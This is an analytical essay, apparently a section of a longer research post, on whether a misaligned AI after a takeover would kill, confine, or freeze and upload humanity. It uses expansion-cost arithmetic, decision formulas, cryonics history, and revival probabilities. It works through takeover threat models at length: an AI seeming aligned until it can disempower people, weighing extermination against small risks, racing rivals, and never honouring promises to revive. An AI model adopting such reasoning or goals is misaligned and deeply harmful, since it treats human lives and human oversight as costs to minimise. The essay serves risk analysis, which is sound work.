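A commenter doubted that the gap could be so small. Shelters have to feed people for generations, while stored people need almost nothing, so the commenter expected shelters to take far more than a thousand times as many resources. Greenblatt replied that upkeep hardly matters in the long run, because after a few decades an AI could give people an entire star using much less than 10^-20 of what it would own. He said the main burden comes at the start, when the AI has to build and supply shelters and gather people into them. To upload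 people instead, it would have to gather and scan them before they died. He thought the delays from sheltering and uploading were both small and roughly comparable.

This reply removes most of the resource advantage that archiving seemed to have. But Greenblatt was describing an AI that had secured power. For an AI that had not, any advantage of archiving over confinement would have to come mainly from the lower risk of escape or revolt.

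### What a delay costs

A delay costs an AI resources because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are moving away faster and faster, and each year some of them pass beyond the reach of anything that could leave the Earth, including light. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out how quickly this happens. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, the region that people could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost is three times the share of the radius lost:

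3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10 a year

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The proportion is nearly the same for any spacecraft that travels at between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. If an AI starts expanding a year late, it reaches everything a year late and loses about this share. The estimates above can therefore be converted from time into resources:

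| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 2 days | 10^-12 | Greenblatt's original figure for keeping people as uploads |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10^-11 | Roughly Christiano's guess for keeping the Earth livable, and Greenblatt's probable limit for gathering people into shelters |
| 1 year | 2 × 10^-10 | Greenblatt's probable limit for leaving the Earth intact |
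| 3 years | 6 × 10^-10 | Greenblatt's outer limit for leaving the Earth intact |
| 5 years | 10^-9 | The longest delay that an AI with a billionth-sized motive would accept |

Greenblatt's figure of a trillionth for uploads would allow a delay of less than two days. No AI could gather and scan everyone that quickly, so it would have to do most of the work without slowing its expansion. He describes how an AI might do this with shelters, building at full speed until it had enough industry to make them, pausing only while it moved people in, and then resuming its expansion.

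The commenter agreed that a year's delay would lose the AI only a small fraction of its resources, but said this was still a lot of galaxies. Ord puts the loss at thousands of stars every second. He thinks the proportion is what matters for most purposes. For example, a civilisation should be willing to wait a year if that improved its chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion, and this reasoning applies directly to an AI's choice.

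By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of losing power would be as bad for a patient AI as a delay of about 5,000 years. If people pose any real danger, that danger matters far more to the AI than the time it takes to house them.

Another commenter under Greenblatt's post compared living people with the computers an AI could make from the same matter. The commenter allotted each person 100 times their body weight in matter and assumed that a kilogram of matter could perform 10^35 operations a second. On those assumptions, the matter allotted to one person could do as much computation in a second as all of today's computers could do in about 3 billion years. The commenter concluded that a misaligned AI would keep people only as uploads, if at all.

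The loss is still a tiny share of the total. Eight tonnes of matter for each of 8.2 billion people is about 6.6 × 10^13 kilograms. Ord puts the number of stars in the affectable universe at between 10^21 and 10^23, with an average mass half that of the Sun. Even at the lower count, people would use less than 10^-37 of the matter in those stars. The commenter's argument works only for an AI that compares each block of matter with its best alternative use, and such an AI would have no reason to keep people frozen either.

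For his figures, Ord assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, but he notes that some evidence casts doubt on this. If the expansion did not accelerate, an AI would probably lose less by waiting. An AI with no interest in distant galaxies would lose almost nothing by waiting.

### A rule for choosing

The three options can be compared with five quantities:

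- **b** is the share of its resources that the AI would give up to keep people alive.
- **s** is the fraction of b that the AI gets from having records instead of living people. It depends on why the AI wants people and on how good the records are.
- **r** is the added chance of losing power, compared with killing everyone.
- **d** is the share of resources the AI loses through delay, compared with killing everyone.
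- **u** is the share it spends on upkeep.

Killing people scores zero, because the AI gets no benefit from them and avoids the drawbacks r, d and u. Confinement gives the AI the full benefit b, minus the r, d and u of confinement. Archiving gives it only s·b, minus the r, d and u of archiving, which have different values.

Archiving beats killing if:

s·b > r + d + u

Archiving beats confinement if the costs it saves are larger than the benefit it gives up:

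(r + d + u for confinement) − (r + d + u for archiving) > (1 − s)·b

An AI would archive people only if both conditions held. This rule assumes that the AI weighs risks in proportion to their size and acts even on a motive worth a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities largely unrelated to their other work, but he thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better.

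Killing people early could be more dangerous for the AI than housing them, in which case even an AI that cared nothing for people might put off killing them.

### Three cases

Suppose that b is 10^-9 and s is 0.5, so the AI would give up a billionth of its resources for living people and half that for records. Archiving and confinement each delay the AI by about six months, which loses it 10^-10 of its resources. Upkeep takes another 10^-12 for records or 10^-10 for confined people. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured or derived them. The table gives the net value of each option in units of 10^-10, with killing set at zero.

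| Case | Added risk from confinement | Added risk from archiving | Net value of confinement | Net value of archiving | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparing people is dangerous either way | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | −9,992 | −9,996 | Killing |
| 2. Sparing people is safe either way | 10^-12 | 10^-12 | +8.0 | +4.0 | Confinement |
| 3. Only living captives are dangerous | 10^-8 | 10^-10 | −92 | +3.0 | Archiving |

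In case 1, the risk outweighs the AI's motive for sparing people by so much that it makes no difference whether the AI would use shelters or freezers. This could describe a weak AI facing armed opposition, for which trying to take people alive is itself dangerous.

In case 2, the AI faces so little risk that it can choose the option it values most, which is confinement. Confinement gives it twice the benefit of archiving, and the loss, though also about twice as large, is only 2 × 10^-10. This case could describe an AI that is already secure.

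In case 3, guarding people adds a one-in-100-million risk, ten times what the AI would accept for them. Archiving them adds a risk a hundred times smaller, which it would accept, and gives the AI half of what it wants from people.

The upkeep figure for confinement is far too high for an AI that owns many stars, but it may not be for one that has only Earth's industry. Early spending on shelters reduces investment in growth. If an AI's industry grows by reinvesting its output, spending 1% of that output on people for two years would delay it by about a week, a loss of about 4 × 10^-12. Most of today's economy serves people, so the share could be much larger at first. Spending a quarter of output for two years would delay the AI by six months, a loss equal to the 10^-10 assumed here.

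With these inputs, archiving is the best option only if it adds a risk below about 4 × 10^-10 (one in 2.5 billion) and confinement adds at least 4 × 10^-10 more risk than archiving does. The first condition is very demanding, but the second is easy to meet as long as people are at all dangerous.

The AI's choice depends heavily on s. If records gave it 90% of what it wanted from living people, it would archive them for almost any reduction in risk. If records gave it only 10%, it would kill them rather than archive them even with no risk, because a six-month delay would cancel the whole benefit.

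The more an AI cares about people, the more likely it is to prefer archiving them to killing them, but the less likely it is to prefer archiving to confinement. An AI that would give up a thousandth of its resources for people could accept a risk of nearly one in 2,000 to archive them. But it would lose a lot by keeping only records, so it would keep people alive unless guarding them added at least that much more risk. An AI that would give up only a trillionth of its resources could not accept even one day's delay to make records. Archiving everyone therefore suits an AI whose motive to preserve people is neither negligible nor strong.

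### Strong enough to capture everyone, but still afraid of them

The low risk in case 3 has to include the risk of capturing people. Archiving beats killing there only if resistance to capture raises the AI's chance of defeat by less than one in 2.5 billion compared with killing. An AI that could capture billions of free, frightened people with so little risk would have little reason to fear them once they were disarmed and locked in shelters.

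The speed required makes this harder. To capture 8.2 billion people in 30 days, the AI would have to take:

8.2 × 10^9 / (30 × 86,400) ≈ 3,200 people a second

If a machine took four hours to preserve each person, the AI would need about 46 million machines working at once, near where people lived. Spreading the work over five years would reduce this to about 750,000 machines, but most people would then remain free for years, knowing that the AI planned to preserve them.

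An AI that owned tens of millions of such machines, along with the robots to bring people to them, could probably guard everyone instead (case 2), while an AI without them would find capture dangerous (case 1). One commenter under Greenblatt's post similarly argued that extermination would benefit almost any misaligned AI that was not powerful enough to ignore humanity. On that view, people survive only if an AI becomes overwhelmingly strong very quickly, so an AI of middling strength that would rather archive them is unlikely.

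A patient AI might never have to choose between killing people and capturing them while it was weak. In *AI 2027*, people willingly give autonomy to AIs that seem aligned, and all appears to go well until the AIs have enough physical power to disempower humanity. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's main writers, says the AIs in the race ending are "not in a rush" and wait until they are almost certain they could survive on their own. Waiting could suit them because, by Ord's figures, a year's delay loses only 2 × 10^-10, and people who trust an AI are not trying to remove it. Freezing people during this period would turn them against the AI, and once it was powerful enough to disempower them, it would no longer need to freeze anyone.

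One exception to the timing problem is an AI that is already holding people in shelters when a new threat appears, such as a rival AI that could free and arm them. It would already have taken the risk of capturing them, so it would only have to choose between continuing to guard them and freezing them. The risk from archiving could then be tiny and the risk from confinement large, as in case 3. This seems the most plausible way for a whole population to end up archived, but the AI would first have to find confinement worthwhile.

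An AI could also archive only the people it feared most, such as engineers and military officers. Capturing a million people in 30 days would mean taking one every two or three seconds, which is far more feasible than capturing everyone. But an AI with only a small motive to preserve people would give up very little for so small a group. If the billionth it would give up were spread evenly over 8.2 billion people, a million of them would be worth about 1.2 × 10^-13, and records of them would be worth half that. The AI would kill them if archiving them added a one-in-10-trillion risk. It might still archive them if it particularly wanted those people, perhaps because they had built it.

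### Killing people first and scanning the dead

Killing people first and then preserving or scanning their brains would avoid the danger of capture and add almost no security cost.

Suppose most brains had decayed before a machine reached them, so the records gave the AI only a tenth of what it wanted from living people. If the added risk were zero, and the losses from delay and upkeep were 10^-12 each, the net value of archiving the dead would be about +1.0 in the units of the table. In case 1, that would be better than killing people and keeping nothing, which scores zero. In case 2, confinement would be much better, at +8.0. In case 3, archiving people alive would be better, at +3.0. But if records of the dead were worth three-tenths as much as living people, the two kinds of archiving would be almost equal.

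An AI with a weak motive to archive people and a lot to fear would have a reason to scan the dead. This would be a bleaker outcome than freezing people alive. The reason is strongest when the AI wants information, or records to sell to a buyer who does not care how it got them.

Making good records of people after killing them may take almost as much machinery as capturing them alive. In *AI 2027*, the AI Consensus-1 kills most people within hours. If 8.2 billion people died over six hours, about 380,000 would die every second, 120 times the rate needed to capture everyone in a month. For a good record, a machine would have to reach each of them within minutes. An AI with robots that close to everyone on Earth would hardly need to kill people before taking them. If it killed people more slowly, it could reach the bodies in time, but the survivors would have longer to fight back.

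Greenblatt's view that killing people at the end of *AI 2027* hardly improved the AI's prospects is a more basic objection. If he is right, killing people brings the AI no security it needs. An AI with a billionth-sized motive would then be in case 2, and killing and scanning people would lose it most of what it could have gained by keeping them alive.

With the illustrative delay and upkeep figures above and no danger from people, killing people and then scanning them is the best choice only for an AI whose motive is between about 2 × 10^-11 and 2 × 10^-10. An AI with a weaker motive would not scan them, and one with a stronger motive would keep them in shelters instead. Consensus-1's behaviour would fit an AI in that range, or one that had not considered the choice carefully.

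Archiving would also fit an AI that wanted to remove threats for its own sake. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which includes gathering power and eliminating potential threats. Lifland explains on AXRP that the team had to guess at a specific goal, and chose AIs that pursue things like power as ends in themselves. He recalled giving that guess a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Such an AI might object to living people long after they had stopped being dangerous. If it also had some small wish to keep them, it might archive them even when it was strong, because a record would satisfy both drives.

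The disagreement over whether killing people helps an AI is hard to settle because even a tiny benefit could matter. Greenblatt's claim that killing people hardly matters to an AI's prospects could be right in any ordinary sense even if killing them raised its chance of keeping power by one in a million. An AI with a billionth-sized motive to spare people would still kill them for that gain. Nobody knows how soon after a takeover an AI could make the risk of leaving people alive as small as Christiano expects, or how it could tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion one.

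### Impatient AIs and AIs in a race

Ord's estimate of how much an AI would lose from a delay assumes that it values resources equally whenever it gets them. An AI that prefers to have resources sooner would lose much more. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that would lose more than one part in a million from a month's delay. If that AI were willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for humans' sake, it would accept a delay of no more than about 43 minutes. If it valued next year's resources 5% less than this year's, as a human investor might, it would accept less than one second.

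An AI this impatient would not pause to build shelters or gather people for freezing. It might still use idle machines to preserve people, but few would be idle during a takeover. Impatience also makes records less valuable, since the AI may get nothing from them until it revives or sells the people. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a revival 100 years away is worth less than 1% of one today.

Impatient AIs may be less likely to take over. Greenblatt points out that they would gain less from a takeover, especially a slow one, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. But Christiano lists impatience, or a high discount rate, among the reasons an AI might kill people, along with disliking them or wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre.

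Even patient AIs can be just as hurried if they are racing one another. An AI that controls everything loses only a few distant galaxies by delaying a month, but an AI with a competitor also loses resources to its rival. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every six months, and one of them pauses for a month to gather people. Its industry will then be about 11% smaller than its rival's. If they eventually divide everything in proportion to their industry, the one that paused gets 47% instead of 50%. That is about 6% less than it would have had, a loss nearly 60 million times larger than a billionth-sized motive would justify. The loss would be greater if the larger AI could defeat the smaller one.

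A commenter under Greenblatt's post argued that when several misaligned AIs exist, each has a reason to attempt a takeover before the others do, even with a riskier plan. AIs in that much of a hurry would be unlikely to have prepared the machines to archive anyone. Killing people is not necessarily the quickest option either, since leaving them where they are takes no time until they get in the way or side with a rival.

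The competitors could avoid most of the loss by agreeing to pause together. If they all paused for the same month, none would fall behind, and each would again lose only about 1.7 × 10^-11 of its resources. Commenters under *But why would the AI kill us?* disagreed about whether AIs could coordinate like this. One thought that several AIs could readily divide the universe among themselves but might forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another saw no reason to expect AIs to coordinate more easily than people do. If they could coordinate, only one AI would need to ask for an agreement to spare people, provided the others cared so little about a month's delay that they would accept a small compensation for it.

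## Holding the records and deciding when to revive

An AI that archived people would hold billions of records. To bring anyone back, it would have to keep the records in good condition for decades or much longer, and then decide when to revive people, with no date fixed in advance. Cryonics organisations have stored frozen people since the 1960s, and most of their early attempts at preservation failed.

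### How keepers lost frozen people

Cryonicists and their associates carried out 17 documented freezings through 1973, and all but one ended in failure, according to Perry (1992, last updated 2014), who works for the cryonics organisation Alcor.

Nine people thawed in a vault under a cemetery in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles. Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, kept them there in three capsules of liquid nitrogen, which boils away and needs regular topping up:

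- Four people shared a capsule that had originally held one. Their relatives stopped paying. Nelson said in a court document that he kept the capsule going for another year and a half, and it appears that he then quietly let all four thaw, by about the end of 1971.
- Three people shared a capsule with poor insulation. Around mid-1974 it turned out to have been without nitrogen for a long time. Nelson testified that he refilled it and maintained it for several more years, although the people inside had already thawed.
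- A six-year-old boy and a man shared a capsule that still worked when Nelson gave up in 1979. They thawed when he closed the operation.

Money was a factor in most, but not all, of the failures Perry describes. Nicholas DeBlasio, a policeman, kept his wife and another woman in a vault in New Jersey. He had no gauge for the temperature or nitrogen level, and he checked the capsule only every seven weeks. In 1978 someone used a heavy object to break ice off the lid and caused a leak. After two more failures, he buried both women in 1980. Other keepers lost interest. One man stopped paying for his father's storage after moving to Australia, and another family gave up after two weeks.

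The exception is James Bedford, whom Nelson's group froze in 1967. His son moved him between storage sites for about two decades before handing him over to Alcor. Inside Science reports that a 1991 inspection found his body still frozen, with no obvious deterioration.

Perry says that failures have since become rare. He works for an organisation that depends on people believing this, but his account of the early years is unsparing. He concludes that only people who have arranged to be frozen themselves should look after frozen people, because they have a personal stake in doing it well.

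Unlike Nelson, an AI could afford the nitrogen and fit every capsule with sensors, or store brains somewhere naturally cold, such as a permanently shadowed crater on the Moon. But even relatives who had cared enough about someone to freeze them gave up, and an AI might be willing to spend only a billionth of its resources on keeping people. The refilled capsule at Chatsworth also shows that a keeper can go on maintaining a record after ruining it, and an AI that never checked its records could do this for centuries.

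Data would be easier to keep, partly because an AI depends on data storage itself. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how an institution run by AI could store copies of the AI's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in several places, so that no single accident destroys them all. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that digital error correction, which uses redundant data to find and repair mistakes, could keep information intact for millions or even billions of years. An AI that protected itself this way could add compact records of people to the same system, and the main danger would then be a decision to erase those records.

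Frozen tissue has no backup. Even if a freezer had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year, a brain inside it would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

### What could happen to people in storage

Copying a record protects it from loss, but another party could steal, alter or run any of the copies. Sandberg (2014) warned in *Ethics of brain emulations* that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation, or copy it undetected. In a talk covered by io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he also said that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes. A paused person would be unable to express theirs for as long as they were stored.

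*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) defines someone as extremely vulnerable to another party if they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from that party, and cannot stop that party from withholding it. People are less vulnerable if several independent parties could help them, or if the party in control has to follow rules. People in an archive run by a single dominant AI would have neither protection and would depend on it completely.

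Chomanski argues that the ethics of creating a vulnerable person depends largely on what others can be expected to do with their power over that person. In his example, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child if one man receives a device that can alter the child's mind or kill the child at any time. Chomanski thinks the offer is acceptable in a world where everyone always acts justly, but wrong in one where people enjoy cruelty. He concludes that competing institutions would protect emulations better than a central monopoly. If rival AIs each held copies of the archive, stored people might have more than one chance of rescue, but more parties would be able to abuse them, and the rivalry could delay revival.

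An AI might have practical reasons to use the records. Nick Bostrom coined the word "mindcrime" for moral harm done by an AI's own thinking, for instance because it contains conscious beings who suffer. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains how this could happen without malice. An AI trying to predict people accurately might model them in such detail that the models were conscious. It might run many models of each person and erase each one when it had its answer.

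A good record would give the AI a detailed model of the person. To learn how they respond to a threat, it could start a copy of them, threaten it, note the result and delete it. A thousand such tests lasting a week each would contain about 19 years of experience, though each copy would remember only its own week. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that running the same mind twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. They also warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal a mind's psychological weaknesses, which an attacker could then exploit in every other copy.

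This is why some outcomes of archiving could be worse than death. Death ends suffering, but an AI could restart a suffering copy from the same saved state any number of times. Age and illness would not limit how long this went on, and the copy might have no way to end its own life. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* commented that many religious people would rather die, especially if death were not too painful, than be uploaded and traded to aliens who would keep them in a zoo.

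The worst cases may be unlikely. Arbital notes that an AI able to model people in such detail might also be able to reason about a range of possible people at once, without simulating anyone in particular. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want to harm people. An AI could also build conscious models of people it had never archived, so archiving adds to this danger mainly by making such models more accurate.

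A frozen brain is harder to abuse than a finished emulation, because a thief would have to repair or scan the brain before running anyone, while the emulation would be ready to run. But frozen brains are easier to lose than data.

### What would count as secure

An AI might plan to revive people once it was secure, but how long that took would depend on what it meant by "secure".

The narrowest meaning is that humans no longer threaten the AI. This is already true if everyone is in storage, so the AI would have to consider whether people would be dangerous once revived. Emulations on a computer it controlled could do very little. People in bodies could do more, but Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could make the danger from humans negligible. On this definition, the wait might last years or decades.

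A wider meaning is that no rival AI threatens it either, including any of its own successors whose goals have drifted. Finnveden and colleagues discuss drifting goals and internal rebellion as threats to a long-lasting AI regime. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions kept their historical rate, but measured in the time digital minds experience, a human would have to live through an implausibly large number of them. An AI society that ran a thousand times faster than a human one, and had one upheaval in each of its own centuries, would have one about every five weeks of ordinary time. If each upheaval had a 1% chance of destroying the archive, the archive would have an even chance of lasting about seven years.

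An archive is therefore likely to survive a long wait only if the AIs settle into a very stable order. Once they had, rivalry between them would no longer be much of a reason to keep people in storage.

The widest meaning is that the AI faces no danger from anyone, including aliens it has not yet met. The AI could never establish this. The far side of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light years away, so a probe would take at least 150,000 years to get there and report back. For the Andromeda galaxy, it would take about 5 million years. The most distant galaxies the AI could reach would move out of contact before a reply could return.

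Unknown aliens are a poor reason to delay revival, because they would be about as dangerous whether people were awake or not, and what matters to the AI is how much risk revival itself adds. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* lists uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond as one reason an AI might spare people. That uncertainty could also be a reason to revive them early. An AI that wanted to remove threats for its own sake, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, might wait anyway.

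Even an AI that cares only about the added risk could keep putting revival off. Let **q(t)** be the risk that reviving people in year t would add, and let **v** be what the AI gains from each year that people are alive, as a share of its resources. Waiting another year is better for the AI if:

q(t) − q(t+1) > v

Suppose the added risk starts at one in a billion and halves every ten years, and that the AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people. The length of the wait then depends on how the AI spreads that value over time:

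- If it spreads the value evenly over a thousand years of human life, v is 10^-12 and the AI waits about 60 years.
- If it spreads the value over a billion years, v is 10^-18 and the AI waits about 260 years.
- If it cares only that people live again at some point, v is zero. It never revives them as long as waiting makes revival even slightly safer.

These numbers are illustrative, but the last case does not depend on them. A patient AI with no deadline could always have a reason to wait another year, even if it sincerely intended to revive everyone.

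### Why nobody could hold the AI to its plan

People who saw this coming might try to make a deal in which they let the AI freeze them without a fight and it wakes them when it is safe. Both sides could gain, because the AI would avoid much of the danger of capturing people and they would avoid being killed. But people can bargain only with their ability to resist, which they would lose once frozen. Anyone who understood this would have less reason to cooperate, so the AI would also be worse off because it couldn't make a promise that people could rely on.

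Relatives of people frozen by Nelson could at least sue. A court ordered him and the mortician who had helped him to pay nearly a million dollars for fraud and emotional distress. Perry reports that the mortician's insurers paid $400,000 and that Nelson paid only his legal fees. After a takeover, no court would have power over the AI, and there might be no relatives left outside the archive.

Bostrom and Shulman discuss making promises binding with a "treaty bot", an AI that two parties who distrust each other could build to enforce their agreement. The less sophisticated party could design the bot and let the other inspect it, which reduces the risk of hidden tricks. Bostrom and Shulman add that this fails if the weaker party cannot build a capable enough bot. Humans probably could not, because the bot would have to be strong enough to compel the AI that had just defeated them, and people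 who could build such a bot might not need the deal.

An AI that wanted to revive people could also set up a check to stop its successors from dropping the plan. Forethought suggests that an institution could periodically reload the original version of its AI to check that later versions still had the same goals, and the AI could use the same method. This would work only if the AI wanted to be bound, and people in storage could not tell whether it had done so. Reviving a few volunteers in public would show that the AI could revive people, but not that it would revive everyone else.

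Rewards from outside might work better, because they would still be available after people lost their leverage. If aliens or acausal trade partners rewarded an AI only for people who were awake and living well, the AI would have a continuing reason to revive the people in the archive. But such partners may not exist, or may want something else.

Bostrom and Shulman propose a similar arrangement with the roles reversed. They suggest that humans may owe compensation to misaligned AIs whose freedom they restrict for public safety. Humans could save copies of the AIs' states during the dangerous period and compensate them once it had passed. The stored AIs could not enforce this either, and would have to rely on people still wanting to honour the promise. But people could also hold one another to it, whereas a single dominant AI would have nobody to hold it to its promise.

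### Would paused uploads ever run?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that an AI that kept people as uploads might leave them paused until it had a reason to start them, such as meeting another AI that valued biological minds. The commenter thought the chance of this was tiny, so being paused was effectively the same as being dead.

Greenblatt agreed that being paused for ever counts as death. But he thought that an AI that had made uploads would run them if there was "literally any motive to run them", because doing so would take very few resources on a cosmic scale.

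Greenblatt is right about resources, provided the AI has moved beyond the Earth. Early estimates put one emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 of today's H100 chips, which would draw 7 to 28 megawatts. At that rate, running 8.2 billion people would take between a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and slightly more than all of it. An AI limited to the Earth could not spare that much, but the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and running everyone would take less than a billionth of that. If emulations became as efficient as the brain, at about 20 watts each, everyone would need only about 160 gigawatts, about 5% of the electricity the world generates today.

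It is less clear that the AI would have a motive to run the uploads. It must have had some reason to make them, which supports Greenblatt, but that may not be a reason to run them. An AI that wants something to sell can leave everyone paused until a buyer appears, and one that is keeping its options open can leave them paused until it learns that it doesn't need them. In those cases the commenter's worry still applies, even though running people would take few resources.

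Greenblatt also claimed only that an AI would run *some* uploads. If it ran a million of 8.2 billion stored people out of curiosity, each person would have about a 1-in-8,200 chance of being run.

A tiny motive can also be a harmful one. Another commenter asked why an AI that acted on small preferences would act only on the ones people wanted, when it might equally well have a small wish to remake the Earth in some strange way. Similarly, if any motive is enough for an AI to start running uploads, a small interest in seeing how people behave under stress would be enough.

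Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if every human dies because of the takeover within 300 years of it. If everyone were still paused after 300 years, nobody could yet know whether humanity was extinct, because he counts paused people as dead if the AI never runs them.

### Forms of revival

An AI could open the archive in several ways, which would differ greatly in how many resources the AI would need and how much the archived people would benefit.

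| Form of revival | What the AI needs | What it costs the AI | What people in the archive get |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bodies | A way to repair tissue, or to build a brain and body from a scan, and a place for people to live | The most, because people need a habitat and may need guards again | Physical life, for as many as the AI houses |
| Emulations | Good scans, rules for how brain cells behave, and computers | Very little for an AI with a star's energy, and little added risk | Life in a computer that the AI controls |
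| A sample | Either of the above, for a few people | Almost nothing | Life for a few, and continued storage for the rest |
| An edited version | Emulations, and knowledge of what to change | Little beyond the emulations, and possibly less guarding | Life for someone the AI has altered |

Waking the original brain would be the hardest for the AI to do. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of methods for keeping brains intact, describes a proposed approach that uses molecular-scale machines. Detailed imaging would first show where each molecule was. A computer would then infer the most likely original state, and the machines would restore it. In a brain fixed with aldehyde, they would also have to recognise each link the aldehyde had formed between molecules, cut it and remove the aldehyde. The review says this is impossible today and a long way off, but notes that cells already repair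 some similar links that occur naturally.

Emulating a brain avoids the need to repair its tissue, but researchers disagree about what emulation requires. *Biostasis* describes one view, that reproducing the relevant inputs and outputs of the brain's parts would be enough. On another view, the emulation's parts would have to act on one another as the brain's parts do, which might take specially built hardware. An AI that held the second view might have to build that hardware to revive people, which would take more of its resources than using its ordinary computers.

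Soares mentions "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" as one possible future for humanity, along with an alien zoo or, with luck, a star. Such an asteroid would suit an AI with a weak motive because it could hold everyone in one place, and the AI could pause them again if they caused trouble.

Reviving only a sample of the archived people would satisfy an AI that liked having some humans around but did not care which ones. An AI might also revive a few people as a trial and never find a reason to continue.

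An AI that still saw people as a threat might want to edit out their hostility before waking them, instead of waiting until it was strong enough to ignore them. An AI might also prefer people with its own improvements. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent. His example is rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a safeguard in which earlier saved states of a mind could approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. An AI with an archive could do this by waking the original and asking. But an AI that was editing people to make them harmless would be unlikely to give them a veto.

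### An illustrative chain

Cryonicists have long tried to judge the overall chance that revival will work. In May 1989, Cryonics (1989), a magazine of the cryonics movement, ran two articles on the question. The same approach can be applied to someone whom an AI has archived in good condition. Suppose the four steps have these probabilities:

1. The record stays intact: 0.9
2. The AI's motive for reviving people persists: 0.5
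3. The AI reaches a position that it regards as secure: 0.8
4. The revival is faithful to the original person: 0.7

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The 0.9 assumes a freezer with a 1-in-1,000 risk of failure each year for a century, but only one of the first 17 people frozen remains frozen. The 0.7 is also generous, since the neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston's team gave a median probability of 40% for emulating an animal's memories from a perfectly preserved brain. Using 0.4 instead reduces the total to about 0.14.

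Multiplying the numbers is correct only if the steps are independent, or if each number already assumes that the earlier steps went well. Several of the steps are clearly related. If the four figures are separate estimates, the true total could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, depending on how the steps are related.

An AI that loses interest in people will probably also stop looking after their records, as many relatives stopped looking after frozen bodies in the early days of cryonics. The records and the motive to revive people would therefore tend to survive together. Suppose the records have a 98% chance of surviving if the motive persists and an 82% chance if it does not, which still averages 90%. The total probability then rises slightly, to about 0.27. An AI that has become secure is also likely to be more capable, and so more likely to revive people faithfully.

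The link between security and motive could work in the other direction, since the more an AI demands before it considers itself secure, the longer its motive has to last. If the 0.9 and the 0.5 are the chances of lasting one century, and the risks stay the same in later centuries, the total falls to about 5% for a wait of 300 years and about 1 in 5,000 for a wait of 1,000 years.

Whether that decline is realistic depends on why the motive might fail. If an AI's goals drift over time, each additional century adds to the risk that it will stop wanting to revive people. If its goals are as stable as Finnveden and colleagues think they could be, the 0.5 mostly reflects uncertainty about whether the AI ever wanted to revive people, and a longer wait makes little difference. But even an AI with perfectly stable goals could postpone revival forever if it only wanted people to live again at some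 point.

The calculation also assumes that an AI which revives anyone revives everyone. If it revived only one person in a thousand, a given person's chance would fall from about 25% to 0.025%. The other 75% would include outcomes in which a person's records decayed or were never opened, which would be much like dying at the takeover. It could also include outcomes in which the AI ran copies of the person for its own purposes. Someone deciding whether to accept storage might give even a small chance of that more weight than the 25% chance of revival.

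## Whether a stored person has survived

A chance of revival is worth something to people in storage only if they are the ones who wake up. This involves three separate questions:

1. Is a person dead while they are in storage?
2. If an AI revives someone from a record, is it the same person?
3. Has the AI wronged them, whatever the answers to the other two questions?

A frozen person might still be alive but never wake. Someone might die while being scanned, even though an emulation with all their memories lives on contentedly. A person might also survive in every sense and still lose most of what they cared about.

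### When a person in storage is dead

Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that most American states follow, a person is dead once their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or once their whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. A patient whose heart stops during surgery and starts again was therefore never legally dead.

"Irreversibly" can mean that nobody could reverse the loss or that nobody will. Doctors usually declare death in the second sense, when a heart has stopped and nobody is going to restart it, even if someone could. Some bioethicists call this a permanent loss. By that standard, a frozen person is a patient if the AI storing them will one day revive them and a corpse if it never will, even if the storage is identical.

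Under a stricter standard, a person is dead only if nobody could reverse the loss, so whether a stored person is dead depends on which technology counts. No hospital today could revive anyone in a cryonics facility, but a superintelligence might. Some of the researchers who surveyed neuroscientists about preserved memories also asked doctors how likely it was that a patient preserved with chemicals and cold could ever wake. The typical answer was 25%. A doctor who gives that answer cannot be sure that the patient's condition is irreversible.

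It seems odd that whether a body is dead could depend on what engineers achieve a century later, when nothing in the body has changed. Defenders of the irreversibility view can reply that the boundary between life and death has always moved with medicine, since a stopped heart was always fatal before doctors learned to restart hearts. This reply is reasonable, but it makes "dead" a description of someone's prospects as much as of their body. People already treat frozen embryos this way. Fertility clinics keep them in liquid nitrogen for years, and nobody calls them dead, because clinics know how to thaw them.

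Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and advocate of cryonics, proposed a different criterion in the early 1990s. He held that a person is dead only when the brain structures that encode their memory and personality are so damaged that nobody could recover them, even in principle. He called this information-theoretic death. He compared clinical death to switching off a computer and information-theoretic death to dissolving the computer in acid.

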